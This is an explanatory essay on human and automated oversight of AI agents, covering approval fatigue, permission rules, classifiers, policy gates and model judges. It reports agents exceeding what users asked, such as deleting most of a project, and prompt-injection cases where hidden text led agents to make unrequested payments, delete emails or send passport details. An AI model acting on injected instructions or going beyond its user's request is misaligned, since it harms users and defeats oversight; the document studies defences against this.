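Coding agents can interrupt their users far more often than the refund agent would interrupt a manager. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing these prompts with an automated classifier that blocks risky actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that supported the decision.

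Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They worked in an environment built for the study, and partway through each session the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

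Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures for the cases in which only one of them caught the danger allow a full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing at random, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who always clicked fastest.

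Fatigue within the session also can't explain the larger failure, because about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early. Some may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their everyday work. Others may not have recognised the danger, or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. Developers whose own files were at risk might read more carefully than these testers, who were not working on their own projects.

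Anthropic also sells the product that performed better. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than repeatedly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's prompt injection results.

Approval rates from ordinary use are harder to interpret, because when harm is rare, careful and careless reviewers both approve most requests. In the invented case above, 96% of the flagged calls are harmless, so a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 96% of them. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts as a sign that many users click without reading, but only a test with known dangerous commands can distinguish careless users from careful ones.

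The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting a task, so they evidently read them. But the rejection rate doesn't show that they would notice a danger in a plan, since they may reject one because they want the program built differently.

### Reviewers over several months

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for a slower change in people who review code written by agents. They followed 400 reviewers of public software projects through 11,429 reviews of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Between the first tenth and the last tenth, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

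The study considers three explanations for the rise in approval rates. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was usually good. They may have had too much to review, since the median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Or they may have become habituated and stopped looking closely. Yu, Jia and colleagues favour habituation, largely because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

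That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a reviewer who approves a change usually has less to say about it, whatever the reason for approving. Developers also updated the agents during the period, and the study did not measure code quality. If the code improved, the reviewers were right to approve more of it and comment less. The proposed changes did not get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers had probably not become more lenient about everything, but better agents would produce the same pattern. Even in the last tenth, fewer than half the reviews ended in approval.

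Reviewers can also lose the skill that the job requires. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects AI agents with what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the moments when it fails. A manager who joins the shop next year may never have handled an ordinary refund, but would have to judge the difficult ones. This is a position paper that draws much of its evidence from other kinds of automation, so how quickly people who review agents lose skill is still uncertain.

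### When people write their own rules

People might make better decisions if they settled some of them before the requests start arriving. Yan, whose test of tool labels came up earlier, tried this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email, travel and spending. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks they had given it, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

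One group of participants approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. A third group began by writing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

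| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of permission prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach blocked overall | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The group with its own rules blocked the least overreach, about 20 percentage points less than the group that approved every action. The difference between the group with its own rules and the group with the model could be due to chance.

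The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group at the time, and the other 15 ran because of an "allow" rule. For private information, "never" would have blocked two unwanted actions without interfering with any task, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

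Participants were also more permissive when prompted than they had said they would be. In 56 cases, a participant got a prompt about an action they had earlier told Yan the assistant should never take. They approved it in 24 of those cases.

The number of prompts can't explain these results, because the people with rules saw far fewer prompts than the people who decided everything. The approval rate was higher partly because participants who wrote "never" got no prompts in that category, which left more willing people to answer. But this doesn't explain the lower share of overreach blocked overall, which includes automatic refusals. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. All three groups reported a strong sense of control.

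The experiment lasted about 11 minutes and put nobody's real money or data at risk. Some of the overreach was also fairly welcome, as all 31 participants whose rules led to a prompt about phoning the airport to confirm a flight approved the call. Still, the result is a warning for the shop, because if its engineers choose "ask" whenever they can't agree on a rule, the protection will depend on how the manager handles each request.

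### How fatigue loosens the rules

People tired of requests can also turn them off in the settings. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and that another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a command can. It also found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off.

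A user who wants to stop approving the same test script 30 times a day might write a rule that allows Python. The rule probably looks narrow to the user, but it also covers any other Python script the agent may write. Anthropic's classifier therefore ignores these broad rules while it is active.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents that had destroyed, leaked or otherwise misused files, or could have. Users' review of the agent's actions played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent had run with automatic approval. In 31, the user had approved a request that did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything. One user turned off deletion protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later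 deleted 90% of the project.

These reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm, because people rarely post about sessions in which nothing went wrong. But they are evidence that looser approval can continue after the task that prompted it is over.

Teams loosen shared rules in a similar way. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) examined nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks on computers. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers usually add an exclusion, which tells the rule to ignore a particular program or type of account. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years after they were added.

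Each exclusion may have been sensible. For example, a rule that reported the deletion of important scheduled tasks raised an alarm whenever Microsoft's antivirus software upgraded itself, so a maintainer excluded the type of account that the upgrade used. But nobody recorded when to reconsider the decision. Dhananjeyan and U suggest that so few exclusions come up for review because people look at a rule again when it raises an alarm, and the exclusion has stopped the alarm. Exclusions lasted just as long on rules that were the collection's only defence against a technique, although there were only 71 of these to compare.

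Some old exclusions are surely still correct, so age alone does not prove that an exclusion is a mistake. The shop could give each one an owner and an expiry date. Somebody would then have to look at the reason for the exclusion and deliberately renew it.

A rule can also become useless without anyone loosening it if it never leaves warning-only mode, which the AI SDK calls shadow mode. Suppose the company in the invented case turns on its gate in this mode and gets 209 warnings on the first day. Enforcing the rule would block 200 legitimate calls, so the engineer postpones enforcement. Improving the rule would take an unplanned week of work. The warnings don't block anyone's work, and after a month nobody reads them. The company still lists the rule among its controls, even though the rule has never stopped a call.

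No published study seems to have counted how many rules get stuck in warning-only mode. When a rule enters this mode, it would help if the company set a date by which the rule's owner must enforce or delete it.

### Fewer and larger decisions

Asking people about fewer things can make them safer reviewers of what remains. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer whose chance of catching a dangerous action depends on the number of requests already handled, ℓ:

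*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

The reviewer catches everything for the first *C* requests. After that, the chance of catching a problem falls by two percentage points per request until it reaches 20%. With *C* = 25, it reaches 20% after 65 requests.

Turan applied the model to 125 agent actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the gate sent the reviewer only the riskiest 64%, the figure fell to 42%, even though the gate allowed some dangerous actions without review. An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one harmful request among many harmless ones.

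The result follows from the assumed curve, as Turan acknowledges, and nobody has fitted that curve to real reviewers. The simulation also assumes that a fresh reviewer never misses anything, which is optimistic, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the start. Still, the simulation makes clear that even a harmless request uses up attention that a later request may need.

One way to reduce approval requests is to let the agent work and have the user review the result once. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command changed and undo its own mistakes. YoloFS still asks before the agent opens sensitive files, because nobody can undo the leak of a password. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, about 99% of the time, and interrupted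 the user less often. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes waited for the final review, where the user had to spot the problem to keep it out of their files.

The shop could hold large refunds until the end of the day and show the manager a single list, with each customer's order history beside the request. This works because a refund can wait a few hours. But if the list had 40 refunds and an "approve all" button, the manager could again approve them without checking each one.

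It could also raise the limit. Suppose 40 requests a day are for between $200 and $300, with an average of $250, and one in 200 is wrong. Paying them all without review would lose

40 × $250 × 1/200 = $50 a day

Reviewing the 40 refunds at three minutes each takes the manager two hours. If the manager catches 14% of the wrong ones, as Anthropic's testers did, the review saves $7. Even catching 90% would save only $45, which may be less than the manager is paid for two hours. The shop would probably do better to raise the limit to $300 and have the manager spend the time on larger refunds, while watching whether customers start to ask for $299.

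Yan suggests that software could propose narrower rules based on a person's past answers. If somebody keeps approving messages to one colleague, the system could offer to allow those messages without asking, but still ask about messages to everyone else. The person would have to confirm the rule, and would then no longer face the same question repeatedly or have to allow a whole category of actions to avoid it.

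### Better precision

If people can read only some of the alerts, the order matters. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested a method that ranks security alerts by five signs of risk. It gives an alert a higher score if:

- the rule that raised it has a high severity level;
- many other alerts concern the same machine or user at about the same time;
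- those alerts are of several different kinds;
- alerts of this kind are rare;
- they come at irregular times, since routine automated tasks tend to run on a schedule.

Across eight sets of alerts, the combined score ranked a randomly chosen real alert above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time on average. Severity alone did so 72% of the time, and random ranking would do so 50% of the time. The method requires no training data and very little computing power.

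Most of the alerts came from test networks, and the experiment measured the ranking but not anyone's fatigue. Ranking leaves the false alerts in the list, but it helps because analysts can start at the top and stop when they run out of time, having probably seen the worst alerts.

The shop's manager could rank fraud alerts this way, putting a small refund first if the customer had three different kinds of warning that day, and might leave the last hundred alerts unread. But the manager can't leave approval requests at the bottom of the list unanswered, because each one keeps a customer waiting.

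The shop can avoid some approval requests by giving its rules better information. If the warehouse records that a returned item has arrived in good condition, a rule could allow a refund of up to the item's price, perhaps as much as $400, without anyone's approval. The manager would then no longer have to review requests they would have approved after looking up the same record.

### Automated review

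The shop could also have a model judge read the cases before a person does. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers, and its performance did not decline in long sessions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's earlier account of the same system, reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls from the company's own staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

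At those rates, the invented company would block about 8 harmful calls and 40 harmless ones. Only 17% of the blocks would be justified, but mistaken blocks matter less than false alerts to a person, because the agent receives the refusal with a reason and usually finds another way to do the task. A person hears about a block only if the agent asks for permission, or after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

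Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and because a model graded the harm.

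Adding a human reviewer after the classifier may help little if that person still has to review everything. In the experiment, testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. Anthropic still advises users to review important changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense if such changes are rare enough for someone to read each one properly, but the experiment did not test this.

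The shop has a manager decide large refunds, and a model's opinion does not replace the manager's decision unless the shop changes its policy. A model could still prepare the case by listing the customer's earlier refunds and pointing out anything that conflicts with the agent's account. But if it also recommends an answer, the manager may just accept it. Mitchell and colleagues describe evidence that people tend to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own, so the shop should show the manager the facts before any recommendation.

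Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise signs of fatigue. Yu, Jia and colleagues suggest rechecking long runs of approvals by the same person. These measures require few resources, but nobody has yet shown how much they help with agents.

The shop can at least measure its manager's attention by planting requests that should be refused, much as Anthropic did. One planted request a day gives about 30 tests in a month. The approvals are worth having if the manager refuses 27 of them, but not if the manager refuses only four, because then the shop is paying for a review that hardly takes place. The planted requests also make bad refunds more common in the queue, which gives the manager more reason to look for them. The shop should tell the manager that it runs these tests, and the gate has to cancel any planted refund that the manager approves.

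## Whether checkable rules capture the purpose of a safety requirement

The shop set its $200 refund limit to limit losses from mistakes and fraud. A manager who sees an odd request for $190 can consider that purpose, but the policy engine only compares 190 with 200 and allows the refund. How much this matters depends on which requirements the shop can write as rules and what those rules leave out.

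### Counting the requirements that rules can enforce

Hong and colleagues went through the policies of three benchmarks sentence by sentence and asked whether ordinary program code could enforce each requirement. They excluded purely informational sentences and demands that no action by the agent could meet, such as a ban on permanently storing personal data. This left 126 requirements.

| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by rules | Share |
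|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| In-car assistant | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| Total | 126 | 93 | 74% |

Most of the 93 need only simple code, such as a check on a call's arguments or a fixed confirmation question. Five, all in the medical policy, need a record of earlier actions or of where data came from.

The other 33 requirements fall into four groups. Some govern the agent's tone, some forbid it to make things up, and some prescribe a procedure, such as asking about the customer before asking about the trip. The rest call for common sense. For instance, an airline's agent may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues point out that a cruder rule could replace this one by blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". Code can enforce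 that rule, but it would deny compensation to a passenger who asks for "something for the six-hour delay".

The medical figure is the least certain. The language model that drafted the policy was told to write verifiable rules, at least for the first 50 requirements. Hong and colleagues also left ten of the 34 enforceable requirements unprogrammed because they required medical knowledge the team lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

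Zheng and colleagues, who built the operating-system gate ActPlane, collected the instruction files that 64 popular software projects keep for coding agents and split them into 2,116 statements. Of these, 1,361 were policies, meaning that they required, forbade or set conditions on an action. A language model labelled the statements, and people checked a sample of 100.

About 17% of the policies concerned only how the agent reasons or communicates, such as an instruction to explain its reasoning before making changes. No check on the system's behaviour could enforce these policies. Another 38% required checking the contents of files, 29% concerned a single event such as running a command, and 16% concerned the order of events or the flow of data.

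Even when a system can observe an action, the policy's wording may not specify which action to check. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" does not name the command that runs the tests. Of the 1,127 policies that a system could check, 73.6% depended on such context. Most required information about the project, and 9.4% required information about the current task, such as whether somebody had approved an update. Among policies about the order of events or the flow of data, 95% depended on context. Only about 22% of all 1,361 policies could therefore become rules from their wording alone.

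An engineer can often supply the missing command once and for all. Zheng and colleagues have the agent supply it instead, because the agent has already read the project. This saves work but also lets the agent interpret a rule meant to bind it. ActPlane limits the risk by preventing the agent from weakening any rule loaded before the agent started.

### Why the shares do not extend to "do no harm"

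This count does not show that rules can enforce three quarters of safety, because most benchmarks had no specific requirements to count. Hong and colleagues first reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents. Of these, 49 gave the agent no safety policy and 19 gave it only a broad goal, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. Those two groups make up 85% of the benchmarks. Only seven stated requirements that somebody could verify, and the other five were unclear.

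The 74% comes from two of those seven benchmarks plus the medical policy, so it measures how often code can enforce a requirement that somebody has already written precisely for an agent with a narrow job. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had verifiable rules that applied across tasks. The software projects in ActPlane's survey are also narrow in scope, since their files concern one kind of work.

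Somebody would have to derive requirements from an aim like "do no harm", and nobody could tell when the list was complete. Hong and colleagues ran an automated hazard analysis, which looks for ways a system could cause harm, on the medical records agent. Even though the agent had one job and a handful of tools, the analysis produced 5,138 candidate requirements. Many of them surely overlap, and the final policy includes only 38 requirements from a small sample.

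People also disagree about what the aim requires. Hong and colleagues tried to infer the rules behind other benchmarks from their correct answers, and found contradictions. In one task from a benchmark for sales agents, the agent is supposed to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a potential customer is "qualified" in light of recent discussions. In another task, the question is almost the same, but the agent is supposed to answer it.

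A count also gives every requirement the same weight, so it doesn't measure how much the enforceable ones matter. Suppose the shop can enforce 15 of its 20 requirements, or 75%. Most complaints might come under one of the other five, such as "treat customers fairly". But the $200 limit, which is enforceable, might alone prevent most of the shop's financial losses.

### Rules, standards and incomplete contracts

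Legal theorists have long studied the gap between a rule and its purpose. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann pointed out that any term for things in the world can turn out to be vague in a case nobody foresaw, a property that became known as open texture. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to legal rules. A rule against vehicles in the park clearly covers a bus, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car, because the people who wrote the rule never weighed quiet in the park against the child's fun. Hart argued that such gaps arise because lawmakers cannot foresee every case and have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee.

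The shop has both kinds of gap. If the agent pays a customer $190 and adds $50 in store credit, the refund limit does not make clear whether that is allowed. The engineers may not have thought of the combination, and the shop may never have decided whether credit counts as money.

Hart held that a judge who reaches such a gap has to make new law. Ronald Dworkin disagreed, arguing that judges work from principles they can find behind the existing rules. A policy engine can do neither. It refuses a request if no rule permits it, and allows the request if a permit rule happens to cover it.

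A legislature can also deliberately leave the details for later. In *Rules versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when somebody decides what they require. For a rule, such as "refunds over $200 need approval", this happens before anyone acts. For a standard, such as "refunds must be reasonable", it happens afterwards, when somebody judges a particular case. Rules usually cost more to create, and standards usually cost more to interpret and apply.

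The better choice therefore depends partly on how often the question comes up. Let *W* be the extra cost of writing a rule, and *d* the extra cost of deciding one case under a standard. Over *n* cases, the rule is cheaper when

*nd* > *W*

Suppose the rule takes $500 of an engineer's time, and asking a language model to apply the standard costs one cent more per refund request than running the rule. The rule then pays for itself after 50,000 requests, which takes 50 days at 1,000 requests a day. If the policy changes every month, the standard is cheaper. This leaves out the cost of wrong decisions, which for refunds is probably larger than the cost of either the engineer or the model.

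*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates how precise a law is from when its content is decided. A rule can therefore make very fine distinctions and a standard can be simple, though people often object that rules are crude. When a rule gives the wrong answer, the remedy may be a more detailed rule.

Economists who study contracts describe similar gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that contracts between people are usually, and maybe necessarily, incomplete, because they do not specify what to do in every situation. They still work because they rely on outside structures such as law and shared norms. A human clerk told to refund up to $200 would know not to refund the same broken cup five times, though no clause forbids it. The paper describes the same gap between the goal designers specify for an AI and what people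 want, and proposes research on AI that can fill it the way people do.

### When the rule holds and the purpose fails

NOMOS, the gate built by Yu and colleagues, provides several real cases. For example, its banking rule on known recipients allowed a payment that only the attacker had requested in eight of 288 attack runs.

The losses were larger with a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, which made such payments in 11 of 140 runs, totaling $41,250. Four payments of $10,000 accounted for $40,000 of this, during a task in which the user had only asked a question. Another rule allowed only changes the user had requested. It should have caught these payments, but its code counted a payment as requested if the recipient was already known.

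The rule for deleting emails had a similar weakness. It checked only that the user had asked for some change, so in eight runs the gate let the Llama agent delete 37 emails on an attacker's instructions.

In both cases the written policy was stricter than the code, since it forbade changes that the user had not asked for in their own messages. In another case the policy itself was at fault. An attacker's text led the agent to email a user's passport and credit card numbers to an address the user had given for an ordinary message. The policy forbade sending such details only if the user had not named the address, so even a perfect translation into code would have allowed the email.

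Rules can also block actions they were not meant to block. For example, the airline rule on basic economy flights blocked permitted changes of cabin. In the successful recordings, it blocked 15 calls, all of which were attempts to change only the cabin.

Many of these cases need only a more detailed rule. The airline rule could compare the old flights with the new ones and block the call only if they differ. The rule on deletions could require the user to have identified the email. The passport case is harder, because a user might well want to send a passport number to a hotel. The gate would need information about what this user meant to send to this address, which only the conversation contains.

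### A judge that reads the policy

A model judge can read the policy as written, along with the conversation. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one that Google offers in preview, in which an administrator writes rules in plain English and a language model applies them. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* explains that the rules are not translated into a policy language, so translation cannot introduce defects.

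A gateway intercepts the response from the agent's model and holds any tool call in it. It sends the judge the proposed call, the user's request, the conversation so far, the list of tools and the company's rules. The judge checks whether the call fits what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules. If either check fails, the gateway replaces the call with a denial and a reason.

Pogorelec describes Google's example of a finance team's agent. Its only rule is that unreleased quarterly results may be sent only to company addresses, however urgent the request or senior the requester. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and refuses one to an outside investor. Then the agent reads a planning document with hidden instructions to delete a folder of drafts. No rule mentions that folder, but the judge refuses the deletion because the user never asked for it. The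 same check might have stopped the $10,000 payments.

A Google engineer warns that the judge's verdicts may vary, and advises customers to log them for a while before enforcing them. The judge also does not evaluate streamed responses, which the model sends piece by piece as it writes them, so an agent that uses streaming runs without this check.

The judge decides from the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies, so customers have to add any other facts it needs, such as the date of the earnings release, to the instructions. This brings back an old problem for the shop, because if the agent claims in the conversation that a manager approved, the judge may have nothing to check the claim against.

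Some of Google's examples are a poor use of a judge. One rule forbids automated refunds above $75, and another accepts refund requests only up to $80. Ordinary code compares two numbers correctly every time, with very little computation. Google Cloud presents the judge as an addition to access controls, and a company could put such limits in the access controls instead.

### What a judge gains from the conversation

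*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) measured how well a judge does in airline customer service. Before each tool call that would change a record, the judge receives the conversation, the airline's policy and a checklist for that tool, which a language model prepared in advance. It marks each item as met or not met, then allows the call or blocks it with a short message about what to do next.

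They counted 43 requirements in the airline's policy and found that 29 depend on the conversation or on what the agent looked up earlier. A guard that sees only the proposed call cannot check those. Let *A* be the call, *H* the history before it and *p* the probability, given both, that the call complies. If a guard sees only *A* and estimates that probability, the lowest average squared error it can reach is

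E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + E[Var(*p* | *A*)]

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history, and the second is the error added by not seeing that history. Suppose that half of all identical booking calls follow a customer's "yes" and half do not. With the history, *p* is always 1 or 0, so a perfect judge makes no errors. Without it, the best estimate is ½, the average squared error is ¼, and any fixed decision is wrong half the time.

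Kang and colleagues compared their judge with Zwerdling and colleagues' guards, which are program code that does not read the conversation. They counted a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts.

| Agent's model | No guard | Coded guards | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The coded guards blocked 71% to 79% of proposed changes, and the judge blocked 37% to 58%. On tasks where the right answer was to refuse, the judge still blocked 35 of the 37 changes that the three agents proposed, while the coded guards blocked 19 of 34. These samples are small, and some of the proposed changes may not have broken the policy. The judge also made little difference outside the airline, where the share of tasks solved rose from 59.6% to 60.5% in retail and from 19.3% to 20.2% in telecom.

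The formula and the airline results are a good argument for reading the conversation, but a rule can also use some of what is said in it. NOMOS, for example, records a customer's "yes" as a fact. When Yu and colleagues built their own version of the judge and compared it with their gate on the airline tasks, agents succeeded in 47.2% of runs with the judge and 47.6% with the gate. Agents solved 38% of tasks in all five attempts with the judge and 32% with the gate, but that difference could be due to chance.

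The judge was much slower than the gate, whose decisions took about three millionths of a second each. The judge needed 347 calls to a language model over 250 conversations, and the average conversation took 37.1 seconds instead of 21.3. The judge's quality also depended on its model. With a smaller model that a company could run on its own machines, the share of tasks solved in all five attempts fell to 16%.

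### How often judges are wrong

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify which rules in a policy a conversation has violated, using 3,000 policies with about 20 rules each. At the easiest level, a model can check each rule separately. The middle level adds exceptions and conditions, so a deadline might waive one rule and a question about someone's location might trigger another. The hardest level has the same structure but uses invented terms that the model has to learn from the policy.

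The best model tested, GPT-5.5, identified exactly the right set of violated rules in 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9% of cases at the three levels. The test is strict, since one mistake among 20 rules counts as a failure. If a model judged each rule correctly with the same probability, and its mistakes were independent, these scores would correspond to about 97%, 95% and 90% accuracy on a single rule (the 20th root of each score). Listing every violated rule is also harder than detecting whether any rule is violated, which is all a gate has to do. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may score better.

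The drop at the middle level is still a warning for the shop, because refund policies are full of exceptions. A typical policy might refuse refunds after 90 days unless the item is defective, and refuse even then if the customer has opened the sealed part. A policy engine applies such combinations of rules correctly every time if somebody supplies the facts.

Judges also make mistakes about facts. In the audit by Yu and colleagues, the model did so in 30 of its 77 disagreements with the hand-written rules. In seven of the 30, it objected that part of the trip might already have been flown, although every flight was still in the future. In six others, it cleared a call with a miscalculated baggage charge. The proportion, 30 of 77, is not an error rate, because it covers only disagreements in a sample that included extra violations. The model also had no checklist of the kind Kang and colleagues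 use. But the mistakes concern dates and sums, which code handles well.

Most of the other disagreements were about interpretation, such as whether the agent had described an action fully enough before asking the customer to confirm it. The policy does not clearly settle that question. A judge will answer it anyway, perhaps inconsistently, and the company may never notice that it needs to decide how much detail is enough. An engineer who has to write a rule for this is more likely to notice.

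A judge that reads the conversation also reads whatever a dishonest customer writes. Kang and colleagues tested this on 24 airline tasks in which the agent should refuse. Without an attack, the agent with the judge handled all 24 correctly in every attempt. When the customer falsely claimed to have a supervisor's approval, it handled 21 correctly in every attempt, compared with 18 for an agent without the judge. The judge's instructions tell it to trust only values that tool results confirm, but this was evidently not always enough. Persistent attackers may succeed more often. In *TACT-Bench*, Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that two defences reduced failures under sustained persuasion by only 8 to 9% on average.

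Persuasion can't change the result of comparing $900 with $200, so an attacker has to falsify a fact instead. The shop can keep the important facts outside the conversation.

### Rules, judges or both

Hong and colleagues argue for using rules wherever they are sufficient. A company that could not survive one leaked patient database needs to know that certain actions cannot happen. An AI judge can make those actions rare, and better models will make them rarer, but nobody can prove that the judge will never allow them.

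Kang and colleagues reply that the certainty applies only after somebody has turned the policy into a rule. If that person misreads the policy, the engine enforces the misreading perfectly. A judge reads the original text for every decision, so a single misreading does not settle them all.

Both points are right, but the two kinds of error differ in how easily they can be found and fixed. Suppose a misread rule wrongly refuses 1% of the shop's 1,000 daily requests. It refuses the same kind of request every day, so ten customers with the same complaint soon lead an engineer to the faulty line. A judge that errs 1% of the time also refuses ten customers a day, but for unrelated reasons, and there may be no line to correct. The rule's error is worse until somebody finds it, but it can then be corrected. If the rule instead wrongly allows payments, no customer will complain, and the error may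 last for years.

The case for using a judge is stronger where the policy has no rule. A judge given the reason for the shop's refund limit might flag $190 in cash plus $50 in credit, while the engine will allow it until somebody writes a rule against it. Researchers dispute whether an agent or its judge should act on unstated purposes. One benchmark in Hong and colleagues' review counts an agent as unsafe if it follows instructions too rigidly and ignores what the user implied. Hong and colleagues disagree for high-stakes work such as updating medical records, where a wrong guess about intent could be worse than a literal reading.

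A company can use both, and the order matters. Suppose the gate allows a call only if the rules and the judge both allow it. Let *e* be the share of harmful requests that the rules stop and *s* the share of the remainder that the judge catches. The share that gets through is

(1 − *e*)(1 − *s*)

If the rules stop 60% of harmful requests and the judge catches 80% of the rest, 8% get through. Wrong refusals from the two also add up. If the rules wrongly refuse 1% of legitimate requests and the judge wrongly refuses 3% of the others, about 4% of legitimate requests are refused. The judge may also be less accurate here than in general tests, because the rules have already removed the easy cases. Anthropic's classifier, which blocked 89% of dangerous commands, might block a smaller share of those that had already passed a good set of rules.

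*Think Before You Act* (2026) tested a layered check. Code verifies what the tool records can establish, such as dates and amounts, and a model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the user requested the action. The check counts an answer as "no" only if the model's probability for "yes" is 5% or less. On telecom tasks, all eight agents improved, and the share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points. On airline tasks, four of six agents improved on this measure and two got worse.

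The telecom result is weak evidence about preventing forbidden actions because the agent's main failure there was giving up too early. One of the checks addresses this by sending the agent back if it ends a conversation with troubleshooting steps untried. The design also loses the main advantage of rules, because after two objections to a change, the next proposal goes through without any check, even if the code had found a clear violation. This keeps an agent from getting stuck, but it also lets an agent break the policy by insisting.

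Filtering the questions is risky too. The method drops any question that the model confidently answers "no" on more than 10% of trial calls, on the theory that such questions are hard to answer from the evidence. This could remove questions about requirements that agents really do fail that often. Without a gate, the airline agent that Yu and colleagues tested broke the policy in most of the changes it made.

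The shop should therefore let the judge refuse requests that the rules allow, but not overrule the rules when they block a request. The engine would check the amount, the order's total and the manager's approval against the shop's own records. The judge would then read the conversation for problems the rules cannot cover, such as a story that keeps changing or a gift of credit that looks like a way around the limit. If an overly broad rule blocks an honest customer, a manager should review the case and an engineer the rule. If the judge could overrule the rule instead, any attacker could try to persuade it to do so.

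The shop can also use the judge's refusals to improve the rules. If the log contains ten cases in a month where the judge refused store credit after a refund had been refused, the shop has to decide whether credit counts towards the $200. An engineer can then add credit to the running total, so that these cases no longer depend on the judge's interpretation.
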